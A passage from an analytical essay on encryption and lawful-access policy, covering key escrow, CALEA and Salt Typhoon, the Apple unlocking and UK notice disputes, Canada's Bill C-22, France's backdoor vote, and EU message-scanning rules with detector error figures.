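Many people didn't trust the government with the keys. When NIST asked for public comments in 1993, only two of the 320 it received were positive. Critics suspected that the NSA was keeping Skipjack secret to hide weaknesses, and that a voluntary scheme was the first step towards a compulsory one. In a CNN/Time poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. Diffie objected that public-key encryption had freed people from relying on a third party to protect their keys, and that escrow would make them rely on one again.

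The chips were also expensive, only one supplier sold them, and a phone containing one might not work with other secure equipment.

In response, the administration kept the escrow but changed almost everything else. It replaced the chip with software, proposed that approved private companies hold the keys, and offered looser export limits to companies that cooperated. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, recalled that officials renamed the policy "key recovery" and marketed it as a convenience for people who lose their keys. More than 50 companies joined an alliance to develop it, though it is unclear how many were sincere. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, belonged to the alliance, but in September 1997 he wrote in the New York Times that the FBI's proposal was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

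Jarvis and Martin conclude that the policy failed mainly because companies feared losing foreign customers. A German bank, for instance, might not buy software if the American authorities could obtain its keys. The administration's best hope was an international agreement that other countries would adopt escrow too. France was in favour, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds. In 1997 the OECD, a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to endorse escrow, and the European Commission rejected it.

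Jarvis and Martin's evidence for this is good but limited. They asked 55 people for interviews and got 11, more than 20 years after the events, and some of the 11 had led the industry's campaign. McConnell also called industry the biggest factor, and he is a more convincing witness because he worked on the side that lost. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and credited court rulings and public anger about privacy. Baker thinks companies' predictions about foreign buyers were never properly tested. He thinks companies could have stored Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, under the control of Turkish courts, but nobody wanted to try, and nobody would rely on the NSA for market research.

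Kehl and colleagues put more weight on the technical flaw, calling Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the chip. Jarvis and Martin reply that the escrow policy was still active three years later and that none of their interviewees named Blaze's work as the deciding factor. Both accounts could be right, because the policy outlived the chip. In May 1997, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, by Blaze, Diffie and other experts, argued that any key-recovery system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than a similar system without key recovery. Jarvis and Martin doubt that this kind of argument mattered much, since officials could accept that escrow added a weakness and still think the access was worth it.

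When escrow failed, the government did not turn to a ban, and within a few years it had also dropped most of the export limits. This counts against the idea that governments ban a technology when they cannot separate its harmful uses from its legitimate ones. The companies that defeated escrow, the more precise tool, would presumably have fought a ban even harder.

### Phone networks built for wiretaps

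Congress did impose a similar requirement on telephone companies. The FBI worried it would lose the ability to tap calls as phone networks changed from analogue to digital. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which gave carriers four years to meet its main requirements.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, describes four capabilities their networks must have. A carrier must be able to intercept a particular subscriber's communications, supply call-identifying information (such as each call's origin and destination), deliver both to the authorities, and do all this unobtrusively without exposing communications the authorities have no right to see.

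CALEA also limits the police. They cannot order a carrier to use a specific design, and a carrier that follows published industry standards meets the law's requirements. Interceptions in a carrier's switching premises, where it routes calls, need a court order or other lawful authorisation, and an employee of the carrier must take part in activating them.

The text of CALEA on govinfo exempts "information services," private networks and most encryption. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. According to Kehl and colleagues, the police accepted this under heavy pressure from privacy advocates, and the legislative history confirms that a carrier may offer encryption that it cannot undo. CALEA therefore ensured that police could collect a suspect's calls but did not guarantee that they could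 decrypt them.

In 2005 the commission extended the law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary phone network. The exemption for encryption stayed in place.

### What the Salt Typhoon hackers took

In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials say China sponsored, had broken into several American phone and internet companies. The FCC's draft order *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) puts the number at eight or more, while Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) puts it at nine or more, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, who was then running for president.

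The official evidence does not prove that wiretap systems let the hackers in. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied "certain information" that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The agencies did not say that the hackers had entered through wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the campaign reached court-authorised wiretap systems, but even that would not mean that the hackers got in that way. The FCC draft attributes the breach to publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

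Without CALEA, the hackers could probably still have broken into these networks, and carriers would still have had call records to steal. But court-ordered surveillance gave the hackers more information to copy. If what they copied included the names of targets, China could have learned which of its agents the FBI was watching.

A June 2022 report on the networks' general security, commissioned by CISA, described "major structural vulnerabilities," and the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to require better security before the attacks. One flaw it described, in an old system for exchanging signals between phone networks, helped the hackers with early reconnaissance, a former official told Gallagher. But they did not use it to break in.

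In January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It expected basic precautions throughout a company, such as changing default passwords and using multifactor authentication, because an intruder who enters through an office computer or a supplier can work towards the surveillance systems. Industry groups objected, and in November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC rescinded the ruling. It decided that this part of the law covers only real-time interception within a carrier's switching premises, and it complained that the January ruling had imposed inflexible requirements on every carrier regardless of size or risk. It preferred voluntary cooperation and narrower rules for particular threats. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, calling the January ruling the agency's only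 meaningful effort in response to the attack.

The dispute continued into 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, concluded in *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rescission was itself a rule, which the commission had to submit to Congress. For now, CALEA requires every covered carrier to build in wiretap access, but the commission reads it as imposing a much narrower duty to protect the network around that access.

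### Targeted use and blanket design

Clipper and CALEA both combine a targeted rule about use with a blanket rule about design. Police need legal authority for each person they tap, but nobody knows in advance whose calls they will need, so the access has to be in every chip or network before anyone becomes a suspect. Clipper's design rule would have applied only to people who bought the chip, so criminals could avoid it. CALEA applies to all customers of every carrier it covers.

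A tool can therefore be perfectly precise when police use it and still put everyone else at risk. Suppose a network has 100 million customers and courts approve 2,000 wiretaps a year, all on real criminals, so the precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero. Suppose the access system also has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes 10 million customers. On average, breaches will expose 100,000 people a year, or 50 for every lawful wiretap. Making the system more secure would lower that number, but choosing suspects more carefully would not. These figures are invented, and much of the disagreement is about how large the risk of a breach would be.

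Governments reply that a warrant limits the actual intrusion. On this view, people lose nothing by owning a phone the police could tap but never do. James Comey, then the FBI's director, made a similar case after Apple and Google announced in 2014 that they would encrypt phones by default. He warned that this would let people "place themselves beyond the law" and wanted companies to preserve access for investigators with a warrant. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA had been right in the 1990s to expect criminals and terrorists to misuse strong encryption. He thinks it is easier to support privacy in the abstract than to live with the consequences of guaranteeing it to everyone.

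The warrant requirement is a good answer to people who equate escrow with mass surveillance, if they trust the officials who hold the keys. Philip Zimmermann, the creator of PGP, told the Senate in 1996 that even a democracy sometimes elects very bad people, who could use the same infrastructure to watch their opponents. The requirement is a much weaker answer to the security objection, because it does not stop hackers.

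*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2015) developed the security objection in response to the renewed calls for access. Its 15 contributors included Blaze, Diffie and other veterans of the 1997 report. The paper pointed out that many modern systems create a temporary key for each conversation and then delete it, so that someone who steals a key later cannot read old messages. Guaranteed access would weaken that protection to some extent and make systems more complicated, which tends to create more security flaws. Anyone who stored the keys would also become an attractive target, since a single break-in could expose a huge number of people.

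They also asked which governments would get access to a product that people use all over the world, a problem Clipper had already faced. They argued that governments should publish detailed technical requirements before passing a law, so that outsiders could test whether the idea works, but they did not prove that secure access is impossible. Salt Typhoon supports their warning about attractive targets. It is weaker evidence about escrow, because the official accounts do not mention stolen decryption keys.

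Jim Dempsey, who worked on the issue at a digital rights group in the late 1990s, told Jarvis and Martin that inaction now favours supporters of strong encryption. In the 1990s it favoured the government, because existing limits on encryption would stay in place. Strong encryption is now normal, so a government that wants access has to force a change, either through a general law or through orders to individual companies.

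## Locked iPhones and encrypted backups, 2016 to 2026

In February 2016 the FBI tried to get into a locked iPhone through a court order directed at one company, Apple. The phone had been used by one of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. Investigators had a warrant to search it and the consent of its owner, the attacker's employer, but not the passcode.

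Six weeks later the FBI opened the phone without Apple's help, so the case is a good test of the measurement claim. If a better-targeted tool reduces demand for a general one, governments that can open a suspect's phone should have less reason to ask for access to everyone's.

### What the FBI asked Apple to build

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the phone's security settings would erase its data after ten failed guesses. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, so ten guesses would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

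The U.S. District Court's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to supply software that would switch off the erase feature, let the FBI enter guesses by computer, and remove the delays between guesses. The FBI could then try all 10,000 possible codes. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. The software was to run only on this phone, and Apple could keep it on its own premises.

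Formally, this order was very targeted, since it covered one phone and a judge had already approved the search. Apple objected that the software would be easy to adapt to other phones and that other prosecutors would ask for it. Winning the case would have given the government a fairly general power, because a court that accepted the FBI's reading of the All Writs Act could issue the same order for the next phone, or order a company to do something more intrusive.

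Prosecutors told the court in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" of helping them complete the search. On 21 March, the day before a hearing, they reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to open the phone. A week later they said the FBI had opened it and no longer needed Apple. The case ended before any higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

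### How hard the FBI had looked

Amy Hess, then a senior FBI official, later raised concerns about how the bureau's technical units had handled the search for a way to open the phone. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) investigated. Its report, *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), cleared officials of making false statements, because the FBI could not open the phone when its director testified to Congress or when prosecutors first went to court.

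But the FBI had not searched very hard. The unit that dealt with encrypted devices led the search, and the chief of the Remote Operations Unit told investigators that nobody had asked him to help. His unit already knew of an outside vendor whose technique was 90% complete. The unit asked the vendor to prioritize the work, and the technique was ready by 16 March (Fortune, 2018).

Hess feared that the head of the unit in charge had not wanted a technical solution because he hoped for a ruling against Apple. EFF (2018) thought the report supported its long-held suspicion that the government cared more about a legal precedent than about this phone. The inspector general put more weight on poor communication between the units, which could explain most of the same facts. Under either explanation, the government asked for a general power before it had finished looking for a targeted tool.

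### Unlocking as the narrower alternative

Opening phones has since become ordinary police work. Companies such as Israel's Cellebrite and Atlanta's Grayshift found flaws in phone software and sold police equipment to exploit them. Police need to have the phone and, in the United States, usually a warrant, under a 2014 Supreme Court ruling. Senator Dianne Feinstein said opening the San Bernardino phone cost $900,000. Two years later, Forbes reported that Grayshift was selling a device that could open 300 phones for $15,000, or $50 each.

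Before the San Bernardino case, computer scientists including Bellovin, Blaze and Landau argued that police should use flaws that already exist instead of making companies add new ones. All complicated software has flaws, so the police would not be creating the weakness. They would have to get hold of a particular device and spend money on it, which gives them a reason to choose their cases carefully, and everyone else would keep their encryption. Unlike the Clipper chip, an unlocking tool can also work on a suspect who chose a phone because the police had no key to it.

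Police reply that they can't rely on these tools. Apple fixes flaws when it learns of them, so a tool that worked last year may fail on an updated phone. After a gunman killed three people at a naval air station in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019, the FBI needed more than four months to open his two iPhones. Small police forces may not be able to afford the best equipment. A tool that requires the phone is also no use against a suspect the police haven't found yet.

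Civil liberties groups worry that unlocking has become too easy. The research group Upturn reported in 2020 that at least 2,000 American agencies had bought phone-searching tools and that police used them in cases as minor as shoplifting and graffiti. The tools can copy almost everything on a phone, so even when police have the right suspect, they may collect far more than the case requires.

Governments that rely on security flaws also have a reason to keep them secret, which leaves users exposed to criminals who discover the same flaws. The FBI did not tell Apple how its vendor had opened the San Bernardino phone, saying it had not bought the rights to the technical details.

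Spyware is the most serious objection. It lets police take over a phone remotely, without seizing it, and the owner may never find out. In 2021 a group of news organisations reported that governments had used Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against journalists and activists. Unlocking equipment can also help install spyware. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that Serbian authorities had unlocked a journalist's phone with Cellebrite's equipment and then put spyware on it. The case for unlocking as the narrower method therefore depends on courts that actually supervise the police.

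With that condition, it still seems much narrower than mandated access. But it did not end calls for such a mandate, even in the United States, its most visible user. When Attorney General William Barr announced in May 2020 that the FBI had opened the Pensacola phones, he also called for legislation.

### Britain's secret order to Apple

British law gives the government a more direct route. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can send a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Officials still need a separate warrant to read anybody's data. Like CALEA, the notice is meant to ensure that a later warrant will work.

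In January 2025 the government gave Apple such a notice. Its contents are still secret, but press reports said it required Apple to remain able to supply users' data in decrypted form. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) explains that the setting creates and stores encryption keys on users' own devices. Apple never holds those keys, so it cannot read the accounts even in response to a lawful request. Without the setting, Apple keeps the keys to most iCloud backups and can answer a warrant.

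Apple could not satisfy such a demand for suspects alone. Once a user's device has encrypted a backup with a key that Apple lacks, Apple cannot hand over the key, even under a warrant. Like the carriers under CALEA, it would need a way in for every user the notice covers. In February 2025, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from the UK rather than add hidden access and keep offering the setting under the same name.

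No public evidence shows that the government asked for the withdrawal. But it deprived people in Britain who were not suspected of anything of Apple's strongest protection for their backups, while a careful criminal could stop using iCloud. The rule therefore became both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, however well the police chose suspects.

The first notice covered the backups of American as well as British citizens, according to *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. Britain dropped that demand after months of talks with the Trump administration, and Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced the change in August 2025. A second notice applied only to Apple's UK customers. Reuters dates it to July, whereas the Financial Times had reported a new order in September 2025.

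The revision made the order narrower, but by country instead of by suspicion. The change came from the American government's objection on behalf of its own citizens, not from a new detection tool, and British users had no comparable ally.

Apple challenged the first notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the claim secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. It later dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought their own claims.

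On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". Government lawyers had argued that confirming this would help hostile actors. The judgment, by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), lists what was already public, including statements by American officials and press reports citing British government sources. The judges concluded that the government had not shown that confirmation would damage national security.

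They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful or how much of its contents the public may see. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), users outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection two days after the ruling.

Secrecy makes a narrow order harder to write as well as to challenge, because outside experts who aren't allowed to read a notice can't do the checking that *Keys Under Doormats* recommended.

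### Canada's "systemic vulnerability" clause

Canada is trying to write a limit on mandated access into the law itself. The government introduced Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, in March 2026. MacSouverain's *Chiffrement, deux démocraties, deux façons de le fragiliser* (2026), a post on a French blog that favours strong encryption, summarises the powers in its second part. The government could require providers to build certain technical capabilities. A minister could also issue an order to a single provider, lasting up to two years, if the intelligence commissioner approves it.

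Canada's Bill C-22 has two safeguards for encryption. A provider would not have to decrypt anything unless it had supplied the encryption and had the means to undo it. The bill also forbids any requirement that would create a "systemic vulnerability", roughly a weakness that exposes people other than the target. According to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), the government maintains that the bill requires no backdoors (built-in means of access) and that providers may decline a requirement that would create such a vulnerability.

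Critics focus on an exception in the definition of systemic vulnerability for risks that relate only to people under a warrant. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told senators that this leaves room to order providers to build access into their systems (*Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, 2026). Suppose a minister ordered a messaging company to add a switch that copies a suspect's messages to the police. Officials could say that the risk relates only to suspects, because nobody may lawfully turn on the switch for anyone else. But the switch would be in everyone's app, where a hacker might turn it on too. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt describe the problem as "backdoors by another name" in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* (2026).

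The claim's supporters should recognise this measurement problem. The clause tries to separate safe access from dangerous access, but it works only if somebody can tell them apart before a company builds the capability. An independent security test might help, although no test can prove that a complicated system has no flaws.

A Senate committee made the clause somewhat stronger in November. It dropped a requirement that a risk be based on recognised international technical standards, but kept the exception for people under a warrant. It also required ministers, over the objection of the bill's sponsor, to be satisfied that each obligation was necessary and proportionate.

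The committee refused to narrow another part of the bill, which would make providers keep metadata, the records about a communication other than its content. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that officials wanted the law to cover location data that providers do not now collect. They told senators that limiting the law to existing records "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation". The government wants a blanket rule in order to have a detection tool later, with providers keeping everyone's records so that police can search a few of them.

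On 3 December Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed a direct ban on using the bill's second part to make companies decrypt data or weaken encryption. The Senate rejected it 49 to 13. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) describes how Senator Tony Dean called the amendment both a threat to lawful access and unnecessary, since the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. When another senator asked how it could be both, Dean replied that he obviously believed it could.

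Supporters compared C-22's decryption clause to CALEA, but C-22 would cover messaging services, which CALEA exempts. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, has told both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its product.

The Senate passed the bill the same day by 58 votes to 6. It now returns to the House of Commons, which passed an earlier version in June and must consider the Senate's changes.

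### France deletes a ban on backdoors

France, by contrast, came close to forbidding the state to make encryption providers weaken their own security, for example with master keys. In early 2025 the National Assembly was debating whether a bill against drug trafficking should give investigators access to encrypted messages. The French Senate responded by adding the ban to a separate cybersecurity bill, as article 16 bis. The Assembly rejected the access proposal, and that autumn one of its committees approved the Senate's article and widened it.

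The bill then stalled for about a year. According to *Loi sur la cybersécurité* (2026), a report by the French parliamentary television channel LCP, well-informed members of parliament blamed the intelligence services, which strongly opposed the article. The government eventually offered not to propose weakening encrypted messaging before the end of the parliamentary session if the Assembly removed the article. On 10 November 2026 deputies voted 69 to 37 to delete it.

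Interior minister Laurent Nuñez argued that the article's ban on backdoors was too broad and would have outlawed intelligence techniques that the law already allows. That may be a fair criticism of the wording, but the deputies deleted the article instead of writing a narrower one.

The vote removed a protection that had not yet become law and replaced it with a temporary political promise. It did not require any company to build a backdoor, and Nuñez said it did not authorise one. LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed the whole bill a week later by 464 votes to 64. Deputies and senators now have to agree on a common text, and the senators could try to restore the article.

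### Why better unlocking tools have not ended the demand

The simple version of the measurement claim doesn't fit this case well. Between 2016 and 2026, police got cheaper and more widely available tools for searching one suspect's phone, but governments kept asking for powers over everyone's products.

Part of the explanation is that the tools do different jobs. An unlocking device opens a phone that the police already have. It does not intercept future messages, and it may not reach a backup on Apple's servers, the kind of data Britain's order concerned. The claim could therefore still hold in a weaker form, that a targeted tool replaces a general one only where it covers the same cases about as reliably.

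The size of the remaining gap is disputed, however. *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, a law article whose abstract Schneier (2026) published in July, argues that end-to-end encryption blocks lawful access in fewer situations than many people assume. It also argues that other digital records have given investigators a "golden age of surveillance". If so, police have less need for mandated access than they say, though a locked phone can still deprive them of important evidence in an individual case.

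Better measurement would also help less than usual because police with a warrant already have a suspect. Even a tool that identified criminals perfectly would not let police read those criminals' encrypted messages. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, the police have already borne much of the finding cost, and encryption mostly raises the proof cost.

Police pay for unlocking phones from their own budgets, while the public bears most of the risk from weaker encryption, so police probably have an incentive to prefer a law requiring built-in access even when it costs society more. As an invented example, suppose that police have 20,000 locked phones a year and that opening each one costs $1,000, for a total of $20 million. Suppose also that the law would cost the police nothing but would impose an extra security risk worth $1 a year on each of 50 million users. The law would cost society $50 million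 a year, but a police force that considered only its own budget would prefer it. That would remain true even if the price of unlocking fell to $50 a phone, or $1 million a year in total.

Many officials also deny that they are asking for a blanket measure. Australia has been able to issue technical capability notices since 2018 but, as far as outsiders could tell by 2024, had never done so. That year its domestic intelligence chief, Mike Burgess, threatened to start using them. He said that lawful access meant targeted action against people under investigation, and that clever engineers could design it without a systemic weakness. Schneier called this the "nerd harder" argument and replied that such targeted actions put every other user at risk. A better unlocking tool cannot settle that disagreement, because people who think built-in access can be made safe have little reason to accept a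 slower substitute.

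## Scanning private messages for child abuse material

Police who hold a locked iPhone already have a suspect, but people who send each other pictures of child sexual abuse often haven't come to anyone's attention. Some large companies therefore look for them by scanning their users' messages with software. The criminal law is targeted, since it punishes only people who share such material or approach children for sex, but the search is blanket, because the software has to examine every user's messages to find the few illegal ones.

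This case therefore tests the opposite of the measurement claim, which is that a better detector makes it practical to search everyone.

### Known images, new images and grooming

Images already identified as illegal are the easiest material to find. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) keep lists of their hashes, strings of numbers that software computes from a picture to serve as its fingerprint. A company computes the hash of each picture its users send and compares it with the list. With simple methods such as MD5, only exact copies match, because changing one pixel changes the whole hash. Microsoft's PhotoDNA instead records how brightness varies across a shrunken, grey copy of the picture, so resizing the original barely alters the hash. This tolerance catches more copies, but it also lets two different pictures occasionally match.

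Hashes cannot identify pictures that nobody has reported yet. To find these, companies train a classifier on confirmed examples to score each new picture, and they choose the score at which they will act. A lower threshold finds more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures. The classifier must distinguish 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds, and it has no information about why a parent photographed a naked toddler. In 2021 Google flagged photos that a San Francisco father had taken of his son's groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google kept his account closed, the New York Times reported the following year.

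Grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them, is probably the hardest to detect. A conversation may contain no illegal message until very late, and an aunt might write many of the same things to her nephew. Software has to rely on patterns in the text and on clues such as an age gap, which may be wrong if people gave false ages when they signed up.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) contains the main official error figures and uses data from five companies that scan messages in the EU. One of them, LinkedIn, found only three illegal images in two years and reported no errors.

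| Company | What it looked for | Errors in 2023 | Errors in 2024 | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | known images | 1.14% of flags | 0.54% of flags | a reviewer rejected the match |
| Meta | not broken down | 0.32% of items acted on | 0.12% of items acted on | Meta reversed its decision |
| Yubo | new images and grooming | 20% of flags | 13% of flags | a moderator took no action |
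| Microsoft | not broken down | none given | none given | Microsoft said it had too little data |

Google's figures are the clearest. In 2024 its software flagged 1,834 items and its reviewers rejected 10, a precision of 99.5%. Meta's better-looking figures probably don't show higher precision, because Meta counted a mistake only if it later reversed the decision. If a user was too frightened or embarrassed to appeal, the flag would have counted as correct. In 2023 users appealed about 254,500 decisions, and Meta restored the content in about 11,600 of those cases, or 4.6%.

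Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, didn't report separate figures for new images and grooming, although most of its cases in 2024 were grooming. The Commission had to rely on the makers of the tools for separate figures. The impact assessment for its 2022 proposal cited Thorn, an American non-profit, which said that 99.9% of its image classifier's flags were correct at a setting that found 80% of the abuse images in a test set. The classifier's precision would probably be lower on ordinary messages, where abuse images are likely to be much rarer than in a test set. Microsoft said that reviewers agreed with its grooming tool on 88% of the conversations it flagged.

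EU law required companies to report errors for each technology separately, but none provided that breakdown. The figures also leave out how much abuse the tools missed. Because the figures are shares of flagged items, they do not give the false positive rate.

Microsoft's data allow a rough guess at how often scanning wrongly flags harmless items. Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and flagged about 32,000 as abuse material, or one in 366,000. If its flags were wrong as often as Google's were that year, it wrongly flagged about 370 items, or one harmless item in 32 million. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless item in a thousand would have produced about 11.7 million false alarms from the same items.

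### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

A company cannot run these checks on its servers if its service uses end-to-end encryption. One way around this is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks content before the device encrypts it.

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos for child abuse material as people uploaded them to iCloud. The phone would compare each photo's hash with a list of hashes of known abuse images and attach an encrypted result to the upload. Apple would be able to read the results only when an account reached about 30 matches. A reviewer would then check the matching pictures before Apple reported anyone. To make it harder for one government to add other material, Apple promised to use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied.

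Apple's threshold of 30 matches made the plan extremely precise. Its tests had produced three false matches in 100 million photos, but Apple assumed a more cautious rate of one in a million. At that rate, about one in ten people with 100,000 harmless photos would have at least one false match. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting 30 would be practically zero. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

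Errors aren't always independent, though, because people take many similar photos and attackers can deliberately create false matches. Within two weeks of the announcement, outside programmers had extracted the hashing method from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that it would run a second, secret check on its servers.

Other critics objected to scanning on phones regardless of its accuracy. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Keys Under Doormats*, argued that a phone that can search for a list of abuse images can search for anything else added to that list. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that client-side scanning is in practice bulk interception spread across every device. Apple said it would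 refuse any government's request to add other material. Britain's later secret notice to Apple suggests that outsiders might have had trouble checking whether the company kept that promise.

Apple paused its photo-scanning plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. On the day it confirmed the decision, it also announced Advanced Data Protection, an encrypted backup setting that it later withdrew from Britain. An Apple executive said in 2023 that scanning everyone's private photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance. The scanner Apple had designed was very precise, and its reasons for abandoning it had little to do with false alarms.

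### The EU's retreat from compulsory scanning

European law treats scanning as an exception to the confidentiality of communications. The ePrivacy directive, which protects that confidentiality, has covered messaging apps and webmail since December 2020. In 2021 the EU passed temporary rules that let companies keep scanning voluntarily, and it later extended them to 3 April 2026.

In May 2022 the Commission proposed permanent rules that went much further. They would have let authorities order a service to search its users' messages for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming, even if the service used end-to-end encryption. The European Parliament responded in 2023 with a narrower version. According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse*, scanning would still be compulsory, but only with a court decision and only for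 users with a known link to child sexual abuse offences.

The Council, which represents the member governments, took two years longer to agree on a position. By July 2025, a draft had limited compulsory scanning to images and web links, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. In September, hundreds of scientists responded in an open letter, which Muffett republished. They wrote that no filter could make it possible to detect known and new material among hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy, calling the task "simply not feasible". In passages Breyer quotes in *‘Danger to Democracy’*, they add that people can evade all known algorithms and that any on-device scanning undermines end-to-end encryption.

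The letter is more convincing about new images than about known ones. Google's figures suggest that hash matching produces few false alarms, at least on Google's servers. They don't show how it would perform on phones, where attackers could study the software.

In November 2025 the Council dropped compulsory scanning. Ambassadors backed a Danish proposal without opposition on 5 November, according to *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), a cable from Germany's Permanent Representation to the EU. The Council adopted its formal position on 26 November. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* notes that the position deliberately left out mandatory detection orders, and CADE Project's *Council agrees on negotiating position for EU rules* reports that it would make the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent. The Netherlands, in a statement published by the Council of the EU, called the removal of compulsory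 scanning a major step forward and mentioned fundamental rights, digital resilience and privacy. Magnus Brunner, the responsible EU commissioner, was disappointed and said he preferred Parliament's version.

The change probably happened because Germany's government came out in October against scanning people without suspicion, which left supporters of compulsory scanning without enough votes. The detectors are unlikely to explain it, since they were much the same in November as in July.

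Meanwhile the temporary rules were about to expire, and the Commission proposed extending them to April 2028. On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter and narrower extension (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). Under its version, companies could have scanned any user's unencrypted messages for known images. They could have looked for new images or grooming only if they had a concrete report about a particular case, for instance from a user.

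Parliament's position is some of the best evidence that accuracy affects the form of a rule. Parliament was willing to let companies use hash matching, the accurate tool, on everyone, but wanted a reason for suspicion before they used the less accurate tools. Accuracy may not have been its only concern, since hash matching also reveals less about an innocent message than text analysis does.

Talks with the Council failed on 16 March, and Parliament voted again ten days later. Patrick Breyer, a former member who campaigns against the scanning rules, wrote that Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown images by a single vote (quoted in Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*). It then rejected the whole extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament, and the rules lapsed after 3 April. Some companies kept scanning anyway, according to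 a report on leaked documents by the German news site netzpolitik.org (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*).

The governments revived the rules that summer. At this stage of the procedure, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including absentees, to reject or change the Council's text, so the text is easier to pass. On 9 July, Parliament adopted the version in its *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 and is valid until 3 April 2028. Companies may again scan anyone's messages for known images, new images and grooming, unless the messages are end-to-end encrypted. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Companies must also report error rates for each technology, which the old rules had also required, but without success.

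The regulation requires tools to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible", but it doesn't set a numerical limit. The less accurate tools were legal again four months after Parliament had tried to restrict them, and no new accuracy data had prompted the change.

### Everyone's messages or only suspects'

The permanent rules are still under negotiation. The Council wants "voluntary" scanning, which means that companies, not their users, choose whether messages are scanned. Parliament wants scanning to be compulsory, but only for suspects' messages.

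| Proposal or law | Who decides to scan | Whose messages | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, May 2022 | an authority, by order | all users of the service or part of it | known images, new images and grooming |
| Council, November 2025 | the company | any user | known images, new images and grooming |
| Parliament, March 2026 (temporary rules) | the company | any user for known images, reported cases for the rest | known images, new images and grooming |
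| Regulation 2026/1881 (temporary rules) | the company | any user without end-to-end encryption | known images, new images and grooming |
| Parliament, November 2026 | a judge | suspects | known images |

Tar (2026) reported in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* that negotiators had settled almost everything except detection by the end of June 2026. Governments doubt that Parliament's version would work in practice. They argue, Meister reports, that police who already suspect somebody have other tools, such as demanding that person's data from the company and examining it themselves. This is a good objection, because scanning is useful mainly for finding suspects in the first place.

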